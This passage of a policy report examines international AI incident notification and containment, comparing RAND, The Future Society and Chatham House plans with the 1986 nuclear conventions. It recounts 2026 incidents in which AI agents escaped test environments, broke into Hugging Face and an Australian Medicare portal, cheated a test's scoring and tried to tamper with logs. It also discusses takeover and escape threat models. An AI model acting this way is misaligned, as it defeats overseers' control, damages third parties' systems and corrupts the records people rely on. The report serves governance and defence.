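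The Future Society states that its recommendations gathered "notable support" but do not represent a consensus, and it gives no vote counts. The clearest majority favoured harmonising how countries prevent, monitor and manage incidents. Some of these participants thought that common definitions and coordinated enforcement were necessary. Others doubted that this was achievable, because countries differ in their institutions and in how much risk they accept. The proposal for emergency powers belongs to the larger group of ideas described only as having "notable support", so it is unclear how many participants backed it.

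The participants found no single good way to make companies disclose incidents, because punishment encourages silence, compulsory reports can become a formality, and voluntary schemes miss serious harm. They also disagreed about whether to impose requirements before harm occurs. Supporters argued that some harm is irreversible and spreads fast. Opponents replied that such requirements are burdensome, speculative, and hard to defend politically against the charge of "overreach". The Future Society recorded this dispute as unresolved, but it sided with the supporters by recommending that companies be required to identify plausible incidents in advance. That recommendation probably reflects the organiser's own view rather than the participants'.

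A government can prepare for AI emergencies without first deciding how to regulate AI. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) presents incident response as one of three capacities that would let the US government manage AI risks without overregulating. Incident response is at least easier to defend to a sceptical legislature than rules about what companies may build.

### Could the response come too late?

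Both plans may fail if the system has spread too far by the time anyone notices. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before people detect the danger. The Future Society goes further and writes that even quick detection followed by a response may not be enough for serious incidents. A parallel session in London, with 76 experts from 16 countries, discussed red lines. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants feared that the time to intervene could run out quickly once a system can deceive people, hide its goals or secure its own survival.

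Gruetzemacher replies that a system that has spread still depends on physical infrastructure, and that to operate worldwide it would eventually need factories and robots as well as computers and power. Containment therefore does not require finding every copy at once, as long as the surviving copies cannot operate freely. But people need the same electricity and computer networks, so leaders might not dare to shut them down. Gruetzemacher proposes building resilience, including backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine, so that a shutdown would do less harm and leaders would be more willing to order one.

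Gruetzemacher also wants to make some kinds of takeover impossible in advance. Autonomous machines could require cryptographic approval built into their hardware, and power plants could have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. The aim, which he takes from other RAND researchers, is to leave even a superintelligent system with only methods that carry a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people to help it. He considers these measures easier to achieve politically than a pause in AI development, but they would take years to build. Persuasion may also work better than he suggests. The experts in London worried that a capable model could talk people into giving it access that the rules deny.

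Other researchers would restrict AI systems from the start. Stix and colleagues advise developers and governments to limit an AI system's operating environment, tools and permissions to what its task requires. At the London session on red lines, some participants proposed denying advanced models any direct access to the hardware they run on or to large financial and cloud services. That would have prevented the agent in country A from renting a server. Stix and colleagues still want emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, because they expect malfunctions to occur sometimes even if researchers solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend.

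Response can also get faster. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relied heavily on AI-based defences to detect and contain an autonomous AI agent inside its own systems in July 2026. This success shows that the first response need not wait for a minister, though it does not show that defenders would catch a system that was better at hiding. The objection is most damaging to plans in which people must debate every step during the crisis. RAND's plan would currently require a lot of debate, because its thresholds and protocols are still unwritten.

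### False alarms and misuse of emergency powers

Acting quickly also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the minister orders a cloud provider to shut down part of its service and the agent was only making an ordinary backup, she has cut off hospitals and banks unnecessarily. After two or three such mistakes, people will be reluctant to act on the next warning. Stix and colleagues fear that without a clear definition of loss of control, people will raise the alarm over lesser events and the public will come to see the danger as speculation.

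The Future Society proposes setting the activation thresholds in advance, so that responses are "timely, proportional, and accountable". In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that good thresholds are difficult to write. They designed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents. They classified five as needing escalation and two as needing an alert, which means sharing information or offering support, and discarded the other three.

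Under these criteria, three events trigger escalation immediately, without proof of harm: an AI system helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's files leave the developer's control, or the developer loses control of the system. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Yet the one case that represented loss of control, in which an autonomous agent pursued aims that conflicted with its instructions, produced only an alert. Gomez and colleagues conclude that current rules tend to miss incidents, often because they require confirmed harm. That is a reason not to raise thresholds just to avoid false alarms. But they tested their criteria on documented incidents, which reveals missed cases much more readily than false alarms.

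Distinguishing alerts from escalation may be more useful than setting any single threshold. A mistaken alert to B and C takes up a few hours of their officials' time, so A can send one on weak evidence and save drastic action for when it knows more. Circuit breakers also limit the harm from a mistake, because they are meant to reset quickly.

Deliberate abuse is harder to guard against, especially under Gruetzemacher's rule that restrictions on a hostile system stay until officials have verified its elimination. It is hard to prove that no dormant copy exists anywhere, so a government that wanted to keep its emergency powers would always have an excuse. Neither RAND's recommendations nor The Future Society's include an expiry date for such powers, court review, or compensation for a company that officials shut down by mistake. The Future Society's term "accountable" would have to cover all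 of these safeguards, but the organization does not explain how.

A government may also abuse its position by doing nothing. In RAND's European exercises, officials who acted against FlowGPT had to admit their own failure and damage a company in which the state had invested. The London experts expected governments and companies to cite national security and the race with China to escape strict limits. An activation threshold could also help here if it required ministers to act, or at least to explain publicly why they had not. The Future Society proposes thresholds that would allow action but does not discuss any that would require it.

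### The seven questions put to both plans

Both plans leave most detection to developers. RAND's proposal to track computing resources could help reveal the rented servers in B. The Future Society would add a legal duty to monitor systems after release, with periodic checks by outsiders. It would also have companies document for regulators how they use powerful models internally, which matters for A because the agent there was an internal tool.

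Somani and colleagues identify the gap in the reporting threshold and ask for it to be filled. The Future Society proposes tiers, with compulsory reports for severe incidents that have already occurred and voluntary reports for near misses and early warnings. Under these tiers, the company in A might have no duty to report on Saturday night, when a report would be most valuable, because its model had escaped but had not yet hurt anyone. The immediate triggers designed by Gomez and colleagues would cover this case.

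The Future Society calls for immediate notification of severe incidents and asks international institutions to set up secure channels for incidents that affect several countries, but it does not make any government responsible for using them. RAND's recommendations on notification are limited to possible mandatory reporting and better international coordination.

Neither plan lists what an urgent notice should contain. The Future Society proposes a public register of AI systems in high-stakes uses, which would record each system's developer, deployer, intended use, known limitations and history of modifications. This could help officials in B identify a registered model. The Future Society also recommends intermediaries that pass on incident reports in anonymous or aggregated form. Such reports would help companies learn from each other's failures but would be of little use to B, which needs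 to know exactly which accounts to suspend.

The Future Society outlines who would have authority in an emergency, proposing emergency powers and named leaders. RAND does not specify this in its recommendations. The plans give the least attention to assistance between countries. The Future Society suggests common protocols among AI safety institutes for containment and recovery, and funding for countries to build their own capacity. Even with these measures, one country would have no obligation to preserve a log or search a data centre for another.

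Both plans are stronger on maintaining readiness. RAND wants developers to hold regular emergency training, and The Future Society adds exercises run by regulators, reviews after each incident and duties for company boards. These measures cover companies and national authorities, but neither plan provides for joint exercises between governments or a way to check that another state has kept its promises.

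## The 1986 nuclear accident conventions and Chatham House's plan for AI

RAND and The Future Society left open whether governments must warn or help each other in an AI emergency. In 1986, states wrote rules on both for nuclear accidents. On 26 April that year, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Most of the world heard about it only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. On 26 September, at a special session in Vienna, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* covers warnings, while the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency* covers help between states. The notification convention took effect quickly, on 27 October, because it needed only the consent of three states and a thirty-day wait. The OECD's Nuclear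 Energy Agency (NEA) now counts 136 parties to it, including four international organisations.

### When and whom a state must warn

The duty to notify begins when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border. It applies only if the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty can apply before any harm occurs, whereas The Future Society's compulsory reports on AI incidents would start only after severe harm.

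The Early Notification Convention lists the activities it applies to: reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites, shipments of fuel and waste, radioactive sources for medicine and industry, and power sources in spacecraft. It covers these whether the operator is the state or a private company under the state's jurisdiction. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, but states may report accidents the list doesn't cover.

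The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every country the accident has affected or may affect. It can contact those countries itself or go through the IAEA. The first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The IAEA must then inform the other parties, its own member states and the relevant international organisations. Each party names an office and a contact point that others can reach at any hour, and the IAEA keeps an up-to-date list of them.

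The state then "promptly" sends a fuller message covering the facility, the "assumed or established cause" and how the accident is likely to develop. The message also describes the release (its form, quantity, composition and height), the weather and water conditions that will affect its spread, measurements from the surrounding area, and any protective measures. The state sends whatever it knows at the time and provides updates until the emergency ends. It may mark some of the information as confidential.

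These rules let officials send a warning before they understand what has happened. In the escaped-model case, A's government could have sent a warning under such a rule on the Sunday, when it knew that files had gone to rented servers in B but not whether an agent or a thief had sent them.

### Asking for help

Under the Assistance Convention, any party can ask any other for help, even if the accident happened outside its territory. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it is free to refuse. Parties tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend and what they would charge. When a request arrives, the IAEA forwards it to states that may have the right resources, provides the resources it has set aside for an initial assessment, and coordinates the international help if the requesting state wants this. Outside emergencies,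 it helps countries write emergency plans and train their staff.

The requesting state directs the operation on its own territory, while the visiting team keeps its own leader. The requesting state reimburses the assisting party unless that party offers its help for free. When deciding whether to charge, the assisting party must consider where the accident began and the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities.

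The liability rules favour the helper. If a foreign team causes deaths or damage while assisting, the requesting state may not sue the helper and must deal with claims from third parties. The requesting state must also compensate the helper for injured staff and lost equipment. These rules do not apply in cases of wilful misconduct. When a state joins, it can opt out of these rules, and it can also opt out of the clauses that protect visiting staff from arrest.

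AI plans barely cover these matters. Suppose B asks A for specialists, who wipe the wrong server and destroy a hospital's records. Under the nuclear rules, B would bear the cost, although the model came from A. That seems hard on B, but without some protection like this, A might not send anyone.

### A 36-hour exercise

The IAEA tests both conventions every three to five years in an exercise called ConvEx-3, based on a simulated accident in a member state. *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (IAEA, 2025) describes the exercise of 24 and 25 June 2025, in which more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations spent 36 hours responding to a simulated radioactive release from Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant. They exchanged information, made decisions in real time and practised informing the public, partly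 through a mock social media platform. The organisers also included cyber threats and physical security problems. Bulgaria and Moldova practised coordinating their protective measures, and expert teams from seven countries measured radiation from the air and on the ground.

In the exercise, the NEA surveyed and reported what governments outside the accident country decided and recommended. This is useful because contradictory advice from neighbouring governments can itself cause alarm. Two rivals, the United States and China, both took part. The United States sent one of the expert teams and China was represented by a medical centre, according to China CDC's *“ConvEx-3 (2025)” International Nuclear Emergency Communication Exercise Successfully Concluded*.

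### When nobody reports

The Early Notification Convention's main weakness is that the state where the accident happens decides whether to report it. The convention sets no radiation level above which a release counts as significant, and it requires notice "forthwith" without setting a deadline in hours. It gives the IAEA no power to inspect the site or to rule that a notice was due, and it sets no penalty for failing to report. Two states in a dispute must first negotiate. If they have not settled it after a year, either can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may exempt itself from both when it joins.

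In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations in at least fourteen European countries found ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance not normally in the air. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, concluded in *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that the ruthenium could only have come from an uncontrolled release. The IAEA asked its members for their measurements and received about 400. The highest was 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre, in Romania on 30 September. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA circulated the data to governments on 13 October, about two weeks after the release.

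French and other European experts used different models to work backwards from the readings. All of them concluded that the origin was most probably the southern Urals, though they could not be more precise. When ASN published its notice, no country had told the IAEA that it was the source. An international commission later examined the case but reached no joint conclusion, which the European regulators' group ENSREG regretted.

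ASN wrote that the 1986 convention required a notice, but it found that the levels in France and elsewhere in Europe had no health consequences, and that food might have exceeded the legal limits only within a few tens of kilometres of the source. A government that wanted to stay silent could therefore argue that the release was not significant for another state.

The International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, leave less room for this. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a report. For any other event, a government has to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that the event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, and it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. WHO can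 also follow up reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them.

Such a decision instrument would suit AI incidents quite well. Its questions could be whether a copy of a model has left the developer's control, whether the copy may be running abroad, and whether an attempt to stop it has failed. Officials in country A could answer these without knowing the cause. But the 24 hours start only once a government has assessed the event, so a slow or reluctant government can still delay notification.

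### Does agreement need a crisis?

The Chernobyl conventions are also an example in a wider argument that governments make such agreements only after a disaster. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues apply this argument to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026 by Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore.

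They see little chance of a binding agreement before that. The United States has no reason to restrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. Middle powers such as Britain worry about losing access to the technology. Governments also lack the staff and computers to check what companies tell them. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

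A crisis can change this by shortening deadlines and weakening vetoes, though only for a while. Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises. In the financial crash of 2007–08, all the major economies suffered at once, economists understood how the crisis spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Lasting reforms followed, including the Basel III rules on bank capital. The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyber crises as a result, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism in place. COVID-19 killed millions but led to few lasting arrangements for dealing with similar threats. The WHO had no enforcement power, and governments argued over where the virus had come from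 and who was to blame.

From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting agreement if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, experts in the field are trusted, and a suitable institution exists. The paper lists loss of control as a possible crisis but does not assess it against these criteria. It would probably fit them poorly. If a model from country A caused damage mainly in country B, officials in B might suspect that A had released it on purpose, and the company might blame a thief. That would resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crash. An AI failure that froze banks in every large economy would fit the criteria much better.

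A crisis is probably not necessary either. States founded the IAEA in 1957, long before Chernobyl, and without it they would have had no obvious place to negotiate in 1986. The United States and China agreed in 2026 on a channel for AI incidents, which suggests that rivals can reach narrow agreements while broader ones are blocked. Wilkinson and colleagues allow for such limited coordination, so their argument is best read as a claim about binding, worldwide rules, which the history supports.

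A more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on governments being able to negotiate after a crisis, and after a permanent loss of control they might not be. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best". But a government that dislikes regulation could use their reasoning as an excuse to wait.

### Treaties drafted in advance

Under Chatham House's plan, negotiators would draft treaties and smaller agreements now, and states would adopt them when a crisis made this politically possible. The model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments were willing to accept it. No sudden disaster made them willing, so the example supports drafting early better than it supports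 the theory that crises make agreement possible.

The 1986 conventions would have been a better example. In the preamble to the Assistance Convention, the parties refer to the IAEA's work on guidelines for mutual emergency assistance, which it had begun before the accident. This work probably helps explain how governments adopted two detailed treaties in five months.

Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for an off-the-shelf agreement. Its scope and function must already be fixed, meaning states have agreed on the main obligations, how to carry them out, the wording and, in outline, how to handle compliance. It must be modular, so governments can choose the parts that suit the crisis, for example by sector or by the institutions involved. It should rely on existing enforcement mechanisms, since a new body would take too long to set up. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates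 financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. Organisations can use such protocols within their own mandates without waiting for a treaty.

The design also treats consensus, formal agreement and implementation as separate steps. Governments could settle what a good emergency agreement would contain without promising to join it. They would leave the hardest questions (enforcement, who bears the burden, and how far the agreement limits sovereignty) until they had to approve it. Informal talks alongside the official ones would let them try out ideas, as happened before Kigali.

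This is a sensible way to get rivals to start writing, because officials from A, B and C could agree on a form for reporting an escaped model even if none of them would yet accept a duty to fill it in. The approach could also make the Venice signatories' global contingency plan more concrete.

But the postponed questions are the ones that matter most once a model has escaped. B needs to know whether it must shut down a cloud provider at A's request and who compensates the customers. If the draft leaves these questions open, ministers will have to negotiate the answers during the emergency, which the draft was supposed to prevent. A treaty that states adopt after a crisis also helps only with the next one. States adopted the nuclear conventions after Chernobyl, too late to help the countries under its radioactive cloud.

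Governments can, however, begin using contact lists, message formats and protocols between institutions before anyone signs a treaty. The 1986 conventions, including the Early Notification Convention, let a state declare that it will apply them provisionally before it is formally bound. An AI agreement could include the same option for its notification modules, which require the least from governments, so that states could apply them while still arguing about shutdowns.

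### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Countries can sometimes detect a radioactive release that nobody reports, as they did when they found ruthenium in their own air and traced it roughly to its source. But a copy of an AI model gives off nothing that a neighbouring country can measure, and sending it abroad may look like sending any other large file. Another country may notice what the copy does, such as attacking a hospital, without necessarily learning which model is responsible or where it is running.

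Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that outsiders monitor the public versions of AI systems for unusual behaviour, much as financial regulators monitor markets. This would not cover an escaped copy, which has no public version. Chips that report how people use them might one day do the job of radiation monitors, but the paper lists them among technologies that do not yet exist at scale. Until they do, an AI agreement would depend far more on the honesty of the company and its government than the nuclear agreement does.

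There are also few reactors, and governments know where nearly all of them are. Radioactive material disperses and decays, and forecasters can predict where the wind will carry it. Copies of an AI model, however, can multiply and spread wherever someone, or the model itself, can obtain computers.

The treaty also covers shipments and spacecraft, and it makes a state answerable for companies under its jurisdiction, so it is less tied to fixed sites than this contrast suggests. On the same principle, A could be required to give notice about its company's model wherever the copies were running. But if the files came from an anonymous download, it might be unclear which state was responsible. An AI agreement would do better to place the duty on both the developer's home country and any country that finds a copy.

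Another difference is that B can protect its people from a radioactive cloud whatever other countries do, by keeping them indoors or banning contaminated food. It cannot protect itself alone from an AI model if a copy in C can restore the one B deleted. The Assistance Convention mainly provides for sending experts to the country that asks for them, whereas A would want B and C to act within their own borders, against customers of their own cloud companies. As a small precedent for this, the convention lets a state ask another to take in patients or evacuees, and the receiving state then organises that help on its own territory.

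Notification is the main reason for the comparison. In 1986 the Soviet Union and the West distrusted each other deeply, yet both had reasons to want a warning of the other's accidents. The Early Notification Convention lets each state keep its reactors and its secrets. China objects to outsiders examining model weights, but it could still accept a similar duty for AI, because a warning need not include the weights. Round-the-clock contact points, a short first message, regular updates and permission to report an unproven cause would all work for software. Detection from abroad was of limited help in 2017, since it did not make any country admit to the release.

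The nuclear conventions are a good model for how one country should warn others of an AI emergency, but not for how to shut down copies of an AI system in several countries at once, because a reactor accident doesn't require this.

### The seven questions for the conventions and for Chatham House's design

| Question | Nuclear conventions | Chatham House's design |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The state responsible; in practice also radiation monitors abroad | Companies, plus outsiders who watch public AI systems |
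| Threshold | A possible release across a border that could matter for another state's safety; no figure | Red lines and trigger conditions, still to be written |
| Notice | Affected states and the IAEA, "forthwith" | Emergency channels from companies to governments and between governments; no deadline |
| Content | A fixed list, with updates | No list; companies could build on an existing reporting framework |
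| Authority | Each state at home; the requesting state directs foreign helpers | Safety institutes with a formal crisis role and emergency powers for governments |
| Assistance | On request, with rules on cost and liability; states may refuse | Rapid-response teams, at first among allies |
| Upkeep | Exercises every three to five years; optional arbitration | Scenario exercises, audits after a crisis and existing enforcement bodies |

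The conventions, as treaties in force, are more definite on notice, content and assistance. They add little on authority because they leave each government to run its own response. Wilkinson and colleagues go further on authority and want governments to have powers that start automatically when a set condition occurs. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary limits on an AI system. Courts would set boundaries on these powers, which the RAND and Future Society plans did not provide for, and the government would have to be open about what it did. Wilkinson and colleagues call the restrictions temporary but do not propose an expiry date.

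The Chatham House paper also proposes giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response. Participants at the Athens Roundtable had worried about giving the institutes enforcement powers. The two views are compatible if an institute diagnoses the problem and another office gives the orders, but the paper does not say exactly how to divide these responsibilities.

The proposed response teams have a different limitation, which is that they depend on alliances. Wilkinson and colleagues would start with institutes in allied countries, drawing on groups such as the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, whose members already trust each other with sensitive information. If a copy were running in a friendly country, this could be faster than a response under the nuclear conventions, because the specialists would already know one another. If C is outside the alliance, the team has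 no way to gain access. The Assistance Convention at least gives C a procedure for requesting help from a rival, with the terms for costs and liability already settled.

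## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and who was told

In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their AI models had entered other organisations' computers during training or testing. No treaty like the 1986 nuclear notification convention covered AI. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that the companies largely decided for themselves whom to tell, when and how.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

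In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got online and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes warning signs its staff had seen for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cyberattack test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July revealed that agents had taken over an internal software store. OpenAI took the store offline, reported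 the security hole to the store's maker the next day, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how much the agents were communicating with each other.

The agents were online again by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

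OpenAI warned Hugging Face on the day it saw the connection, but the break-in had ended a week earlier and Hugging Face had already found the intruder itself. By 30 July, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents had also used accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI also reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

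Stopping the research model took longer than giving notice. By 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models. On 29 July they shut down one more version, which they had since found still in use. Since a company overlooked a running copy on its own machines, officials searching rented servers in several countries would probably overlook some too.

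### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research published an analysis of how the agents had behaved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

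Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved in the attack, but the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR counted about 700 attackers. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. The agents were trying to beat the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scoring system to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs, which is worrying because investigators rely on logs to find out what happened.

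METR says that, apart from passages marked in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The narrow range of dates covered is a bigger limitation, because it leaves out the signs in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, and the alert of 19 July. For anyone planning a warning system, the most useful question is why OpenAI's staff did not act sooner, and the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of that.

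### The Medicare statistics portal

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June, during a task to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information.

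Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, adds the dates when Services Australia contacted the country's signals intelligence agency and OpenAI.

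| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old training and test runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox |
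| 14 September | They begin checking whether the reported weakness is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have all heard |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details, and officials get a technical briefing |
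| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The email named an affected page and explained the weakness in enough detail for Services Australia to find it. It also said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and it offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing on 22 September, twelve days after OpenAI offered one.

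### Australia's response and OpenAI's apology

Albanese announced the break-in after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the company had taken far too long to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. The government closed the portal, moved its data to more secure systems, set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The break-in also gives the government another argument for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

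Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. He was concerned that the agent had got past the portal's protections without being asked to. If the threshold for notification were based on harm, OpenAI would probably not have had to tell Australia anything. Fischer and Presta find that none of the year's break-ins clearly met the definitions in American state reporting laws.

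OpenAI apologised on 28 September. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that the company should have responded better and offers to work with Australia on how developers and governments disclose and respond to such incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that the company promised money for cyber defences and a local response taskforce. OpenAI also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June.

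Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. By then OpenAI had notified Australia of a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). At the same hearing, Anthropic said a review of its records had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. The growing list of sites is a good reason to require updates after a first warning, as the nuclear convention does.

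### Gemini, Claude and a shared testing firm

In May, a security firm called Irregular was testing whether Google's Gemini models could retrieve information from a fictional company inside an environment that was meant to be closed. The environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Gemini entered the systems of three real companies. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), it stopped once it recognised that they were real, and it reportedly took no information.

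Irregular says it notified the AI companies concerned in late July. Google's security team contacted the three affected companies, but Sabin does not say when. The public learned of the incidents from the Wall Street Journal in mid-September, and Google confirmed them on 18 September. Fischer and Presta criticise Google for waiting nearly two months and speaking only when the newspaper asked for comment. But if Google told the three companies promptly, the people who most needed to know did not have to wait for the newspaper, and Google's public silence mainly harmed others who could have learned from the mistake.

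Anthropic went public sooner. After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, it searched 141,006 past test runs, some from as early as April, for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the search found three incidents across six runs. The models had entered the systems of three organisations after being told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access. Anthropic published these findings on 30 July without naming the organisations. It said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

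Anthropic later published a fuller report on the incidents. The company paused training in late July and built a tool that monitors a model's actions and blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Meta also disclosed a break-in that happened during testing and said it was investigating.

The Gemini and Claude cases fit LeCun's view that these incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, since people had left a connection open and told the models that the targets were imaginary. His view fits the two OpenAI cases less well, because those agents got past controls meant to stop them. Whatever the cause, the owners of the systems needed a warning. An agreement that covered only "loss of control" might leave out the Gemini and Claude cases.

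Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the same security problems had led to the incidents at several AI companies. If somebody had spotted the fault in May and told all of Irregular's customers, each could have checked its tests two months earlier. A firm that tests models for several developers can see patterns that each developer alone would miss, so a reporting rule should probably cover testing firms too.

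### Who noticed the break-ins

| Break-in | When it happened | When the developer knew | How it found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | An internal alert, then comparing evidence with the victim |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | A review of old runs |
| Gemini | May | Late July | Apparently from the testing firm |
| Claude | April to July | Late July | A review of old runs |

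Only Hugging Face is known to have detected its break-in at the time. The Australian government learned of its own almost three months later, and only because OpenAI sent an email. A country that relies on its own monitoring may therefore never learn that a foreign AI agent has been in its systems, unless the agent breaks something.

The developers had evidence of the break-ins in their records of what the models did, but mostly did not look at it until July. The Hugging Face incident then prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old runs. One company's public disclosure thus helped uncover break-ins elsewhere, which is an argument for the incident registry that scientists requested in October. Relying on such disclosures to detect emergencies is worrying, though, because nobody searches for other cases until the first becomes public.

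OpenAI's tools raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the people who saw it let the test continue, so more monitoring alone would not have solved the problem. RAND's recommendations on escalation apply here. The staff on call needed a rule that an agent leaving its permitted area triggers a shutdown, or at least a call to someone more senior.

### Notice across a border and the missing contact point

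OpenAI, an American company, emailed its warning to an Australian agency. Albanese blamed the company for sending it late and to the wrong address. The records suggest that Australia also lost time. Staff took almost 36 hours to find the email, and the officials responsible for national cyber security and AI safety didn't learn of it for about another week.

Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* directs anyone reporting a cyberattack to a form on the Australian Signals Directorate's website. OpenAI instead described a "security vulnerability", and staff first checked whether it existed, as they would with any tip of that kind. Neither the form nor the process for handling such tips seems designed for a foreign company that wants to report a break-in by its own model. A contact point like those under the nuclear convention would have saved most of the nine days.

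A suitable address would not have prevented the 29-day gap between OpenAI's internal record and its email. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It could also have reached senior ministers. Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and says Altman did not mention the incident. The lack of a suitable address was therefore a smaller problem than the lack of a duty to send a short first message within a day or two, even with the cause and extent still unknown.

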